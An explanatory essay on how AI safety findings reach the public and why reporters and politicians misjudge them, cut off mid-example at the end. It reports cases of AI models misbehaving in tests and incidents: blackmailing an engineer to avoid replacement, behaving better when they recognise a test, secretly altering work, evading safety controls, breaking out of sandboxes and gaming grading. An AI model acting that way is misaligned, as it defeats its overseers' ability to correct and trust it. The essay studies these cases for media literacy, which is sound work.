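# Why journalists, politicians and investors find AI safety hard to report and judge

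## Who carries AI safety findings to the public

AI safety is the research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including harm their developers did not intend. AI companies, universities, government institutes and nonprofits do this work and publish the results in technical papers and long reports that few members of the public read. Most people hear about the results from investors on television, reporters, columnists and politicians. Nearly all of them are non-specialist commentators, people who speak publicly about AI without having built or studied AI systems.

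A reporter who learns that a chatbot hid information from its testers usually cannot see the test, repeat it, or tell whether the testers set it up well, whereas a reporter covering a house fire can go and look at the house. The reporter relies on somebody's account of the test, the editor relies on the reporter, and a senator who quotes the story at a hearing relies on both. Early errors tend to survive because hardly anyone later in this chain can catch them.

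### Some basic terms

A language model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to produce text of its own. Most chatbots now run on one. A programmer writes the rules of a tax calculator by hand, but a language model gets its behaviour from training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that during training the model processes a vast number of examples, and when it makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections among its many small processing units. The resulting model can be very capable, but when it does something strange, its makers have no list of rules to consult and have to investigate by testing it.

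An evaluation is a planned test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Developers report the tests they ran on a new model in a document that Anthropic and OpenAI call a system card and Google calls a model card. The system tested is often an agent, which carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a computer. Bengio and colleagues consider agents riskier because people have less chance to step in before a failure does damage.

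Misalignment is behaviour that departs from what a system's developers or users intended. The word sounds grave, but it covers behaviour that varies widely in seriousness. A headline about "misaligned AI" could refer to a chatbot that flatters its user instead of correcting a mistake, or to an agent that conceals its actions from the person supervising it.

People who write about AI also separate present harms from catastrophic risks. Bengio and colleagues count scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual sexual images among the present harms. Catastrophic risks are events that would do enormous damage but have not happened, such as an attack with a biological weapon that AI helped someone to build, or a loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. Some subjects fall into both categories, because criminals already use AI in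 cyberattacks and a bad enough cyberattack would be a catastrophe. A reporter can interview the victim of a scam, but for dangers that depend on future systems, Bengio and colleagues draw on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis, which are harder to cover through interviews. The two also compete for space in the news. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons.

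### From the laboratory to the headline

Safety findings start with whoever ran the test, which is often the company selling the product. According to UN India's *AI explained*, which summarises the work of a UN scientific panel, developers conduct many safety assessments of their own systems. Unless their staff disclose it, nobody else will know how many attempts they made, what instructions the model had, or which results they left out. The staff also work for a business that earns money by releasing models. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers have incentives to keep important information to themselves, and that the pace of competition can push them to put speed ahead of managing risk. An outside evaluator has no model to sell, but usually needs the developer's cooperation to test one before release.

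University researchers build their reputations mainly by publishing papers, and explaining a paper to someone outside the field is a separate skill. In *NLP Meets the World*, Wilson (2025) looked for press guidance suited to researchers in natural language processing, the field that language models come from, and found very little.

At a university, the finding then goes to the press office. Press officers need to understand a study well enough to know which simplifications would make it false, but their job is to get it noticed. *Are scientists to blame for sensationalist science news?* (Cutts, 2026) describes university press releases as advertisements that look like news stories, which institutions write to get the media's attention.

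Her example can be compared with the original paper, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), which reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, online recruits worked through fraction problems. One group had an AI assistant for twelve problems, then lost it without warning for three more. On those last three, this group solved 57 per cent and skipped 20 per cent, while people who had never had the assistant solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent. The comparison was not quite fair. The researchers had dropped participants who could not solve easy fractions, but weak participants in the AI group could pass that screen with the AI's help.

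A second, larger experiment fixed this, and the gaps shrank. The AI group solved 71 per cent of the problems and the others 77. Persistence was measured by how often people skipped problems. The AI group skipped 10 per cent and the others 7, a difference small enough to be chance. The difference was clearer among people who said they had mostly asked the assistant for answers. Those who had asked for hints did about as well as people with no assistant, but participants chose how to use it, so this comparison cannot establish cause. A third experiment tested reading comprehension. Liu and colleagues urged caution about treating the results as broad evidence that AI lowers persistence at every task.

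Public accounts of the study left out the caution. In May, Cramer (2026) appeared under the headline *Cognitive scientists found using AI for just 10 minutes impairs brain performance*, though the researchers had measured answers to fraction and reading questions. Live Science, in *10 minutes is all it takes*, claimed that AI erodes the reader's motivation. In October, the press office of the University of California, Berkeley, announced a "landmark study" showing that ten minutes of AI "erodes your ability to persist at hard things."

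Cutts recounts that the biologist Carl Bergstrom objected, comparing the experiment to giving one group of diggers shovels and another trowels, then taking the shovels away halfway through. Rachit Dubey, a co-author, replied that the press was misrepresenting the study and that the authors never endorsed such language. Bergstrom rejected this defense. He argued that a newspaper may refuse to let scientists check its story, but a university press office will let them check its release, so the authors had a duty to do so. Cutts agrees that scientists have considerable control over press releases and far less over news coverage.

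It is hard to blame only the press office or the newspapers, because Liu and colleagues themselves wrote that AI assistance "erodes" people's capacities to regulate effort and persist through difficulty, and that the effects appear after a session of 10 to 15 minutes. They urged caution two sentences after the word "erodes", but the press office kept that verb and the number of minutes.

A reporter who receives such a release should find out what the researchers tested, under what conditions, and how large the effect was, but the job doesn't leave time for that. In Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*, Marisa Porto, who teaches journalism at the University of North Carolina, says that the news business rewards whatever is new and that even a day's delay can hurt a story. She thinks coverage lacks follow-up reporting on whether a product worked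 and what downsides it had for the people who used it.

Editors decide which stories run and at what length. A good editor notices when a claim goes beyond its evidence, which requires knowing roughly what evidence would support it. Editors also watch their rivals. Charlie Warzel of *The Atlantic* told Straight Arrow that journalists swarm to a subject because it fills their social media feeds and the whole world seems to be discussing it.

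Then somebody, often not the reporter, writes a headline of about a dozen words to catch readers' attention. Leeman (2026), in *Open AI Admits to List of 'Concerning' Behaviors in Tech*, reported that OpenAI had itself released a list of troubling behaviour by its models, which included concealing information and mistakenly uploading files to the open internet. The word "admits" makes the disclosure read like a confession, and a developer that wanted to avoid such headlines might reasonably conclude that it should disclose less.

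Some claims reach the public without going through most of this route. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on the social platform X that he was resigning over what he saw as the irresponsible development of AI. MPR News ran an Associated Press account the next day, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, added that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, had replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Coxon appeared on Fox News later that month to discuss the prospects of a deal between President Trump and China. He was offering a judgement about risk rather than the results of an evaluation, so a reporter without technical training had little to go on beyond his standing and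 that of the people who agreed with him.

### Politicians and investors

Politicians and investors hear about findings late. They also make news themselves, because journalists report on speeches and sharp falls in share prices.

A politician can question an AI policy proposal without knowing how to train a language model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a briefing booklet for policymakers, suggests asking anyone who proposes a policy what evidence they are relying on, such as test scores, experience with systems in use, historical analogies or expert forecasts. It also suggests asking what evidence would change their mind, and whether it will arrive before the chance to act has gone. Politicians need some background to recognise a bad answer, but elections give them little reason to acquire it. Voters seldom thank a legislator for preventing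 a disaster that nobody saw, and they may well remember a warning that came to nothing.

Timing adds to the problem, because governments need science to guide their rules for AI but may lose the chance to act before the science is firm. The UN's scientific panel on AI described this difficulty in its first report, released in July (UN, 2026). Bengio and colleagues call it the evidence dilemma, and they also stress that governments acting early may instead entrench measures that do not work.

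Investors are more narrowly concerned with whether a finding will delay a product, lead to a lawsuit or new regulation, or drive customers away. Their clients pay them for returns, so they may care more about a flimsy finding that moves the share price than a serious one with no visible effect on a company's earnings.

### Three explanations of poor coverage

One explanation for poor coverage of AI safety is that reporters and politicians lack technical fluency, which means knowing enough about how people make and test AI systems to ask good questions. Without it, on this view, they repeat weak claims and pass over strong ones, so teaching them should improve coverage. *The Case for Journalism on AI* notes that the demands of the job make it hard for reporters to take time off to learn.

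A competing explanation is incentives. Felix Simon, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Straight Arrow that reporters tend to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny, and Porto blames much of the trouble on speed and the economics of the business. If they are right, even a reporter with a doctorate in machine learning would file a hurried story, because that is what the newsroom can afford. Shakeel Hashim, a journalist at Tarbell, a nonprofit that supports AI reporting, told the podcaster Daniel Filan in *Shakeel Hashim on AI Journalism* that some reporters do need educating, but he thought the main shortage was money to pay them.

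The remaining explanation is that perhaps nobody could report AI safety cleanly, because the field has not settled its own questions. Bengio and colleagues describe an evaluation gap, meaning that test results from before a system's release do not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the world. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), addressed to a leading machine learning conference, adds that reproducibility failures cluster around the safety claims with the gravest consequences. Wilson observes that researchers even disagree about whether words such as "understand" and "reason" apply to language models at all. The Federation of American Scientists distinguishes people who think AI is mostly hype, people who think it is a powerful but normal technology, and people who expect machines far more capable than humans. These groups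 will disagree about how worried to be even when they see the same evidence about AI and cyberattacks, so an accurate news story might still leave its readers confused.

These explanations can each be partly true, but they point to different remedies. A training course doesn't give a reporter more time before a deadline, and scientists would still disagree if the deadline were longer.

Critics also disagree about whether the coverage is too alarmed or not alarmed enough. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, accuses the press of spreading baseless doom in the weeks after Coxon's resignation, and Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, thinks that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on it. Hashim, in *The media reckons with AGI*, instead urges newsrooms to stop treating artificial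 general intelligence, or AI that matches people at nearly every mental task, as a fringe concern. He recalls that journalists failed for decades to take the scientific consensus on global warming seriously after the climate scientist James Hansen warned the US Senate about it in 1988. The Columbia Journalism Review has described several well-known technology writers making a similar appeal to their colleagues. Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, complains, as many readers probably would, that the coverage leaves them "uncomfortably short on answers."

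## What someone must understand to judge a safety claim

Reporters and politicians can judge an AI safety claim without being able to run the tests themselves, much as a juror can weigh DNA evidence, provided somebody has explained what the result proves and what it leaves open. They mainly need to understand several distinctions that are easy to miss. Developers train a model rather than write its behaviour line by line. Test conditions differ from ordinary use. What a model can do (its capability) differs from what it tends to do when left to act (its propensity). A score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing models, measures something narrower than the broad ability people take it to show. A forecast holds only under certain conditions and comes with a probability.

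Few people would dispute this in principle, but it is harder to remember when reading a headline about an AI that blackmailed an engineer. That story was widely reported in 2025 and is still a good case to learn from.

### Behaviour comes from training

A language model's behaviour comes from training, which happens in stages. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the first stage uses text from the internet, other datasets and material generated by other models. Further training is meant to turn the result into an assistant that behaves according to a written statement of values.

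When a model does something alarming, usually nobody programmed it to. While developing Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025, Anthropic found that early versions would readily plan terrorist attacks if instructed to. Anthropic addressed this partly by restoring some training data that had been accidentally left out. Some early versions also took on the persona of a deceptive AI, probably because their training data included published transcripts from Anthropic's research on deceptive AI.

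A developer who finds a bad behaviour in a model can only train against it and test again, and so can't be as sure that it is gone as a programmer who has removed a faulty rule, who can be fairly sure. A model may also respond differently to the same prompt each time, so testers run a scenario many times and usually report the result as a rate. The rate means little unless the reader knows what the testers counted.

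### The blackmail test

In the best-known test of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic told the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to the company's emails. The emails implied that the company would soon take the model offline and replace it, and that the engineer responsible was having an extramarital affair. Anthropic also told the model to consider how its actions would affect its goals in the long term. The model often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer called off the replacement. It did so in 84 per cent of runs even when the emails said that the new system shared the model's values.

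The 84 per cent refers to runs of one scenario, which Anthropic's researchers had designed to elicit blackmail. When the model had other options, it strongly preferred milder methods, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. In this scenario, the researchers left it only two options, which were to blackmail the engineer or accept replacement. That is why Anthropic could also call such extreme actions "rare and difficult to elicit" in the same document. The researchers concluded that the behaviour did not seem to reflect a tendency present in ordinary contexts.

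Anthropic's follow-up study, *Agentic misalignment*, extended the test to 16 models from several developers and varied the conditions. In the main version, the model's goal of serving American interests clashed with the company's new plans. Across these conditions, the results for Claude Opus 4 alone ranged from nearly always to never.

| Condition | Runs in which Claude Opus 4 blackmailed |
|---|---|
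| Threat of replacement and a conflict of goals | 96% |
| The same, plus an instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage | 37% |
| Threat of replacement, no conflict of goals | 86% |
| Neither a threat nor a conflict | 0% |

Each of these figures is Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate in one situation, not its overall rate. Comparisons between models also depend on the situation. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 blackmailed in 80 per cent of runs under the first condition but in none once the conflict of goals was removed. Anthropic had also repeatedly revised the prompts to make two of its own models misbehave, and did not search for scenarios that might make the other models do so. Ranking the models by these rates would therefore have been unfair to Claude and perhaps too favourable to other companies' models.

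The researchers acknowledged the study's limits. They knew of no such behaviour in real use, and wrote that the study did not suggest models blackmail people spontaneously. Their scenario forced the model to choose between failure and harm, which seldom happens in real workplaces. They had also put the affair and the replacement close together in the material, which may have nudged the model to use one against the other.

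Critics are right that the researchers cornered the model, as the researchers had said themselves. The result still has value, because nobody told the models to blackmail anyone, and an explicit instruction not to do so failed more than a third of the time. The researchers were testing whether safety training would hold under pressure, and in most of these models it did not.

The qualification is also short enough for a news story. Fortune (2025) reported within two paragraphs that the experiment was "highly engineered" and left the model only two real options.

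### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Axios' first-day story, *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025), emphasized ability. The researchers had measured propensity, which is how often the model would threaten blackmail when nobody asked it to. Ability was the least surprising part of the result, since a model that can write a persuasive email can also write a threatening one, and showing that takes no special test.

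For other dangers, the model's capability matters most. Axios also reported that Anthropic had placed Claude Opus 4 at Level 3 on its four-point risk scale, largely because the model might help produce nuclear and biological weapons. Even a model with no harmful tendencies could be dangerous in this way, because the person who wants to build the weapon supplies the intention. The main thing to know is therefore whether the model could give that person real help.

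A model's capability and its inclination to misbehave can change separately. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4 was about as inclined to misbehave as its earlier models, but that the risk might still have risen somewhat because the new model was more capable and people would probably give it more powerful tools. A reporter who asks only whether the new model is "better behaved" would miss that possible increase in risk.

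Someone judging a safety claim must also know which version of the model was tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it schemed so readily, although Apollo did not think the model capable of catastrophic harm. Anthropic attributed much of the scheming to that version's excessive obedience to harmful instructions, which it later reduced. But Apollo did not repeat its tests on the finished model. A reporter would therefore be wrong to write that evaluators had opposed releasing the model customers got, and would have no evidence for writing that Apollo had cleared it.

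### When a model recognises the test

People drive differently when they notice a police car. Something similar may happen with language models, and it makes good results hard to interpret.

In one version of the blackmail scenario, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to work out first whether it was in a test or in real use. Over 500 runs, it stated that the situation was real about a fifth of the time, and in those runs it blackmailed 55.1 per cent of the time. When it stated that it was in a test, the figure was 6.5 per cent. This suggests that artificial tests might understate the problem. It does not prove it, because the model sorted the runs itself and its stated reasoning may not reflect what actually produced its behaviour. (Whether a word like "recognise" even applies to a machine is a separate dispute.)

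Later models did far better on the same kind of test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports two deceptive actions across about 52,000 prompts from an enlarged set of scenarios. However, this model was also much more likely to say that it might be being tested. Outside evaluators noticed this too, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. Anthropic found that the model generally behaved "unusually well" after saying so.

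The next model behaved almost perfectly, but Anthropic declined to publish the full scores. *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* explains that the model remarked on the artificial setting so often that the company did not trust the results to represent behaviour in a real emergency. Anthropic would still have worried about a bad result. A model that recognises a test may pass for that reason alone, though a failure would still reveal a problem.

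By May 2026, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had scored perfectly on the blackmail test, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. The company's researchers now believed that the blackmail came mainly from the first stage of training, and that later training had failed to discourage it. That later training had consisted mostly of ordinary chat, with little to prepare a model for acting through email and other tools.

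The researchers also tried to train the behaviour away. Training on examples that closely resembled the test and showed the model behaving well cut misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. Adding ethical reasoning to the examples brought the rate down to 3 per cent. A much smaller set of examples, in which a human faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice, worked equally well. Training on prompts very similar to the test could also lower the blackmail rate without improving the model's results on a separate assessment.

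Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reported that Anthropic claimed to have "fully removed" the behaviour from newer models. That overstates the models' safety, the opposite error to treating the 2025 result as a description of everyday life. A perfect score means only that the behaviour did not appear on this test, and Anthropic acknowledged that its methods could not yet rule out a model choosing catastrophic action in some other situation.

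In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested current models from six developers in new scenarios and found new failures. Some models secretly altered their assigned work or helped a user hide fraud. These scenarios were simulations too, and the researchers designed them to look for misbehaviour. They ran each model 20 times per scenario, which they considered enough to show that a behaviour recurs but too few to rank models. By their statistical method, a model that behaved well in all 20 runs could still misbehave about one time in six.

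Real incidents have also exposed gaps in the tests. In September 2026, a few months after OpenAI's agents broke into the Hugging Face platform, Anthropic reported on four cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises that were supposed to have no internet access. Anthropic thought the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, but its checks before release had given no sign of anything so serious. It said that designing tests that represent real use is an open research problem.

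### Matching the claim to the test

*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a brief for policymakers from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), recommends catching claims that go beyond their evidence by asking what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match.

A test can directly measure some things, such as accuracy at arithmetic, but not abstract qualities such as intelligence. High marks in arithmetic are good evidence that a model can serve as a calculator but poor evidence that it is intelligent, because intelligence involves much more than arithmetic.

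The brief's main example is GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions. Its full name includes the phrase "Google-Proof". Even experts with doctorates answer only 65 per cent of the questions correctly, so a model with a high score has done something difficult. Salaudeen and colleagues consider what such a score could support by testing it against three claims, each broader than the last:

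1. The model can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The benchmark mostly supports this, because experts wrote the questions and they resemble other examinations at that level.
2. The model can accurately answer graduate-level questions in specialised sciences generally. This needs more evidence, including questions from fields such as medicine and engineering, and some that do not supply a list of answers to choose from.
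3. The model has a general ability to reason. The benchmark largely fails to support this. Researchers would need to test other kinds of reasoning, such as logical puzzles or philosophical argument, and compare the results with established tests.

A press release can move from the first claim to the third in one sentence. A reporter without technical training can notice this just by finding out that the test consisted of multiple-choice questions in three subjects.

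The method has limits. Salaudeen and colleagues describe their own scoring of GPQA as subjective, and two careful people could disagree about how much evidence the second claim requires. More importantly, a claim that one test fails to support may still be true, so a politician who read the brief as proof that AI cannot reason would also be concluding more than the evidence supports. The brief appeared in September 2025, and a year later Anthropic reported improved scientific and mathematical reasoning based on a range of other tests.

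Salaudeen and colleagues concentrate on claims about capability, but say that their questions also suit claims about risk. One newspaper account of the blackmail research made a claim that did not match the test. The researchers ran one scenario 100 times, and Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96 of the runs. The Jerusalem Post reported misconduct "in as many as 96% of tested scenarios", which would mean that the model misbehaved in nearly every situation the researchers devised.

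### From a test result to a number of cases

Suppose a developer tests a model in a situation designed to provoke a harmful behaviour, and the behaviour appears in 10 of 1,000 runs. Suppose also that people have 100 million conversations with the model, and that this situation arises in one of every 100,000. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The test gives a rate of 10 in 1,000, or 1 per cent. The provoking situation arises in 100 million divided by 100,000, or 1,000 conversations. If the model behaves in those conversations as it did in the test, the expected number of cases is 1 per cent of 1,000:

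100,000,000 × (1 ÷ 100,000) × (10 ÷ 1,000) = 10

"AI does this" is a bad headline for such a result because it suggests that the behaviour is typical, when it is absent from all but about 10 of the 100 million conversations. Even in the provoking situation, the model behaves properly 99 times out of 100. A reader who applied the 1 per cent failure rate to all the conversations would expect a million cases, about 100,000 times the actual number.

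It would also be wrong to say "this never happens". Ten people would encounter the behaviour, which could be a lot if it were blackmail or dangerous medical advice. A company might deny the problem in good faith, because it would be very hard to find by reading conversations. Someone who read 10,000 at random would have about a one in a thousand chance of finding even one case.

The expected figure of 10 is uncertain, because ten cases in 1,000 runs are compatible with a true rate between about 0.5 and 1.8 per cent, which would mean 5 to 18 cases. The other assumptions are even weaker. Outsiders rarely know how often the provoking situation arises, and the model may act differently outside the test. If it misbehaved five times as often when the situation didn't look like a test, there would be 50 cases. If use of the model grew tenfold, the number of cases would too, even without any change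 in the model.

An accurate report would include both rates. It might explain that the model did this in 1 per cent of runs of a test meant to provoke it, and that the developer thinks such situations come up in one conversation in 100,000. If the developer has not estimated the second rate, readers should learn that too.

Published safety figures often leave out information needed to judge them. Anthropic reported that it caught Claude Mythos 5.1 evading safety controls, or launching other agents with permission checks turned off, in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the outputs it monitored from use inside the company. It thought the model was trying to finish users' tasks and had no separate aim. Even a rate this small could mean nearly 10,000 cases in 100 million outputs, so a reporter would need to ask how many outputs the company had monitored.

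### Reading a forecast

The calculation above is a forecast, and it depends on its assumptions. Some developers now make such forecasts in a way they can check. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI researchers replay past conversations through a new model before its release and count the bad responses. They used about 1.3 million conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. For GPT-5.4, they finalized their predictions before looking at any data from real use.

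The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 92 per cent of cases where the rate of some misbehaviour later changed by at least half. Predictions from deliberately challenging prompts were right 54 per cent of the time, little better than chance. This is good evidence that ordinary conversations are a better guide to ordinary use. But the method works best for fairly common faults. The behaviour in the invented example occurs once in 10 million conversations, so a replay of 1.3 million would probably miss it. The researchers present their method as a complement to traditional tests, and tests that deliberately provoke a model remain useful for finding rare behaviour.

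Forecasts of catastrophe are much harder to check, because there is no large set of past catastrophes to test them against. In September 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour by its models as "low rather than very low". It said the change reflected greater uncertainty about its own assessment after the incidents in its security exercises. A headline announcing that the new model was more dangerous than its predecessor, Claude Mythos 5, would have misread this, and the new model had done better than Mythos 5 in an automated check for misaligned behaviour. One reader may take "low" to mean one chance in a hundred and another one in a million, and no later event could show which of them had understood the company correctly. A reporter can at least ask for a number, the period it covers, and the safeguards assumed.

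Even a numerical forecast is easy to misjudge afterwards. If someone gives a disaster a 10 per cent chance and it does not happen, that does not prove the forecast wrong, since it also implied a 90 per cent chance of no disaster. It takes a long series of forecasts to check whether events rated at 10 per cent happen about one time in ten.

The conditions behind a safety claim matter as much as the number it reports. In its blackmail study, Anthropic warned about models with access to sensitive information and the power to act without supervision, and recommended that humans approve any action with irreversible consequences. If companies follow that advice and no blackmail occurs, a columnist may later call the warning a false alarm.

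## The dispute over saying that AI thinks, wants or goes rogue

Even when reporters understand a test, the obvious verbs for describing it cause problems. "The model decided to blackmail the engineer" is short and clear, but it may give readers a false idea of the machine. Researchers call this anthropomorphic language, meaning words that describe a machine as if it had human thoughts, wishes or feelings. Reporters, philosophers and AI company staff argued about such language throughout the late summer of 2026, and in September a style guide endorsed one side.

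### The AP's rule

Many American newsrooms follow the Stylebook of the Associated Press (AP), a news agency. On 23 September the AP said on the Stylebook's X account that AI systems "do not think, feel, want or understand" and told journalists to avoid language that gives AI human characteristics. It suggested that stories instead cover the system's function and how reliably it works, name its makers, and identify the people it might affect. *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* (Landymore, 2026) collects angry replies to the post.

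The AP had already advised journalists against giving AI systems human characteristics or gendered pronouns in earlier guidance, which Meir announced in *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*. It also reminded them that people with their own biases and aims build these systems. A writers' guide called *AI* reproduces some of the entries, including the AP's explanation that the systems' responses can make them seem to think and feel, although they do neither.

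In May 2026 the AP Stylebook added an entry on "AI agent", a term it uses for systems designed to act autonomously for a person or institution (Roush, 2026, *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry*). So the AP accepts that these systems act, but it objects to saying that they have minds.

### The case for the rule

Supporters of the rule say that humanising words hide who is responsible for a system and make it sound more capable than it is.

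In the Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*, Anika Collier Navaroli, who writes an advice column for journalists, says she had lost count of the stories about agents "going rogue" after OpenAI's agents broke into the Hugging Face platform. She compares the agents to a young relative who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi because the child had learned on an earlier holiday that the password was a surname and a room number. Nobody would say that this child had escaped containment or attained superintelligence. When journalists borrow such language from AI companies, she argues, they help the companies avoid accountability for flaws that people designed into the product.

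Navaroli's comparison works well against "rogue" and "superintelligence", but it is an odd argument against "think" and "want", because the child did both. She herself attributes the child's success to pattern recognition and "a ton of motivation".

The linguist Emily Bender and the computing researcher Nanna Inie want a much more thorough change in wording. In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (2026), they sort the words they object to into groups, including words for thinking, emotion, communication and agency, and propose replacements, such as "the students used ChatGPT" for "ChatGPT assisted students". They object to "struggles" because it suggests that software has feelings. In Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About AI*, they object even to "ignore", on the grounds that only something able to pay attention can ignore anything.

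The change improves the sentence about the students, but an editor would reject some other replacements. Bender and Inie suggest replacing "AI agent" with "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator", which they like partly for its ugly acronym. They admit that some of their phrases are clunky, but they also wanted phrases that need no explanation, and this one would take a paragraph to explain.

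Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and writer on technology, focuses on who benefits from saying that AI goes rogue. *Models Don't Go Rogue* (Salvaggio, 2026) points out that OpenAI had switched off its models' safety mechanisms for the test that led to the break-in, set them tasks no model had ever solved, and left them an indirect route to the internet. *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’* (Salvaggio, 2026) argues that talk of rogue machines shifts accountability from the company to the machine and encourages governments to regulate the product rather than the company.

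He also claims that the industry rejects explanations based on design "outright". That goes too far, because he took his facts about OpenAI's choices from OpenAI's own technical report and from one by METR, an outside evaluator.

People can object to this language and still think AI can do harm. Salvaggio grants that a machine whose text can run code has acted in the world, whether or not it intended anything. Archer (2026) follows the title *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* with the words "But they still pose risks." Davis, however, worries in *AI needs a new vocabulary* that human terms can exaggerate the threat.

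### The case against it

Alan Rozenshtein, who works at Anthropic, doubted that a style guide "should be making such confident metaphysical pronouncements". Even Landymore, who firmly supports the AP, concedes that there is some disagreement among philosophers and scientists about whether models think or feel. But the AP could keep its advice without taking a position on that question. It could tell reporters to leave out claims about a machine's mind because they can't confirm them, as careful newspapers do with many other claims.

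Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, replied that AIs "clearly" think and understand. OpenAI's models had solved a famous mathematical problem, and he argued that any definition of thinking that excludes a system able to do this on its own must be bad.

This is a good argument about "think" and "understand". We normally judge whether people think or understand by what they can do, as a teacher does when deciding whether a pupil understands fractions. Bender and Inie would answer that software performs calculations and that the thinking belongs to the people who use it, but it is hard to see what result could count against that view. The argument gives little support for using "want", though, and none for using "feel". The AP put four verbs into one sentence as if the same judgment had to apply to all of them, but someone could reasonably believe that a model understands number theory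 and doubt that it feels anything.

Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, noted that an AP film review had described Optimus Prime, the robot hero of *Transformers*, as mourning and loving. He wrote that people routinely use mental words "without literal commitment", and that people who write style guides should distinguish between using a word and believing it literally applies. Goedecke (2026) gives a better example in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*: we say that Amazon "wants" something without supposing that the company has feelings.

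Shevlin is right about how people talk, but readers of a story about an AI agent often do not know how literally to take a verb such as "wants", and the reporter may not know either. By contrast, everyone knows that Optimus Prime is fictional, and most people have a fair idea of what it means for a company to want something.

All three critics work for companies that build AI. Talk of thinking machines may help their employers by making the product sound impressive and, if Salvaggio is right, making the company sound less to blame. But a company might equally prefer its product to sound like an ordinary tool. Hurley (2026), in *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI*, found people at OpenAI on opposite sides. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, insists that the technology is a tool, while a researcher there who posts as Roon thinks that picturing "guys living in computers" will prepare people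 better for the future. Shevlin's colleague Atoosa Kasirzadeh wants safety researchers to stop using words such as "suicide" for an agent's shutdown.

A person's employer matters most when they ask to be trusted about things outsiders cannot see. These critics were not asking for that kind of trust. Anyone can read the film review, or consider what a mathematical proof shows about thinking.

### Predicting a machine by its goals

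The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a way to use mental words about machines without first settling whether they have minds. In what he called the intentional stance, we predict what something will do by treating it as having beliefs and goals. Someone playing against a chess program expects it to move its queen out of danger because it "wants" to win and "knows" the queen is under attack. The prediction is usually right, and the player can make it without seeing the code. Dennett contrasted this with the design stance, in which we predict what something will do from what its makers built it to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set.

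Safety researchers have to predict what models will do in untested situations, and goal language helps. Blocking a bad command solves the problem if the model merely tends to produce that one command. But if the model behaves as though it has a goal, it may try another route when one is blocked, so researchers should look for other routes before calling the model safe.

Goedecke argues that treating agents as human-like explains the Hugging Face break-in better than treating them as ordinary programs. Agents cooperated for the benefit of the group, divided into planners and executors, and in some cases accepted their own shutdown for the common good. He also cites as evidence the agents that argued or refused to cooperate. But because humans both cooperate and refuse, the comparison would have fitted almost any outcome, so it is much less useful for prediction than he suggests.

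A claim about a goal is useful only if it rules something out. Anthropic's blackmail study allows a rough test of the popular explanation that the models wanted to survive. If they did, they should have resorted to blackmail whenever they faced replacement, even when the company's plans did not conflict with their assigned goals. Claude Opus 4 usually resorted to blackmail without such a conflict, but GPT-4.1 never did. The explanation therefore predicts Claude Opus 4's behavior fairly well and GPT-4.1's poorly, and we can tell this without deciding whether either model really wanted anything.

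Salvaggio accepts this use of the intentional stance. He often asks what a model is trying to do, and objects only when designers don't go on to ask where the "trying" came from. He also thinks the design stance on its own can make a model seem more predictable than it is. His position is much closer to Shevlin's than to a strict reading of the AP's rule.

The strict rule would also make some safety research hard to describe. Bender and Inie would replace "goal" with "success condition", which sounds like a target the developer set. Researchers worry about misalignment because a model may end up pursuing something other than that target, and this is hard to explain without the word "goal".

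### One incident in three versions

A reporter could describe the Hugging Face break-in in several vocabularies. In mental terms, it might go like this:

> OpenAI's agents realised that their task was impossible. They wanted a good score anyway, so they left one another secret notes and decided to hack Hugging Face to find out how OpenAI would grade them.

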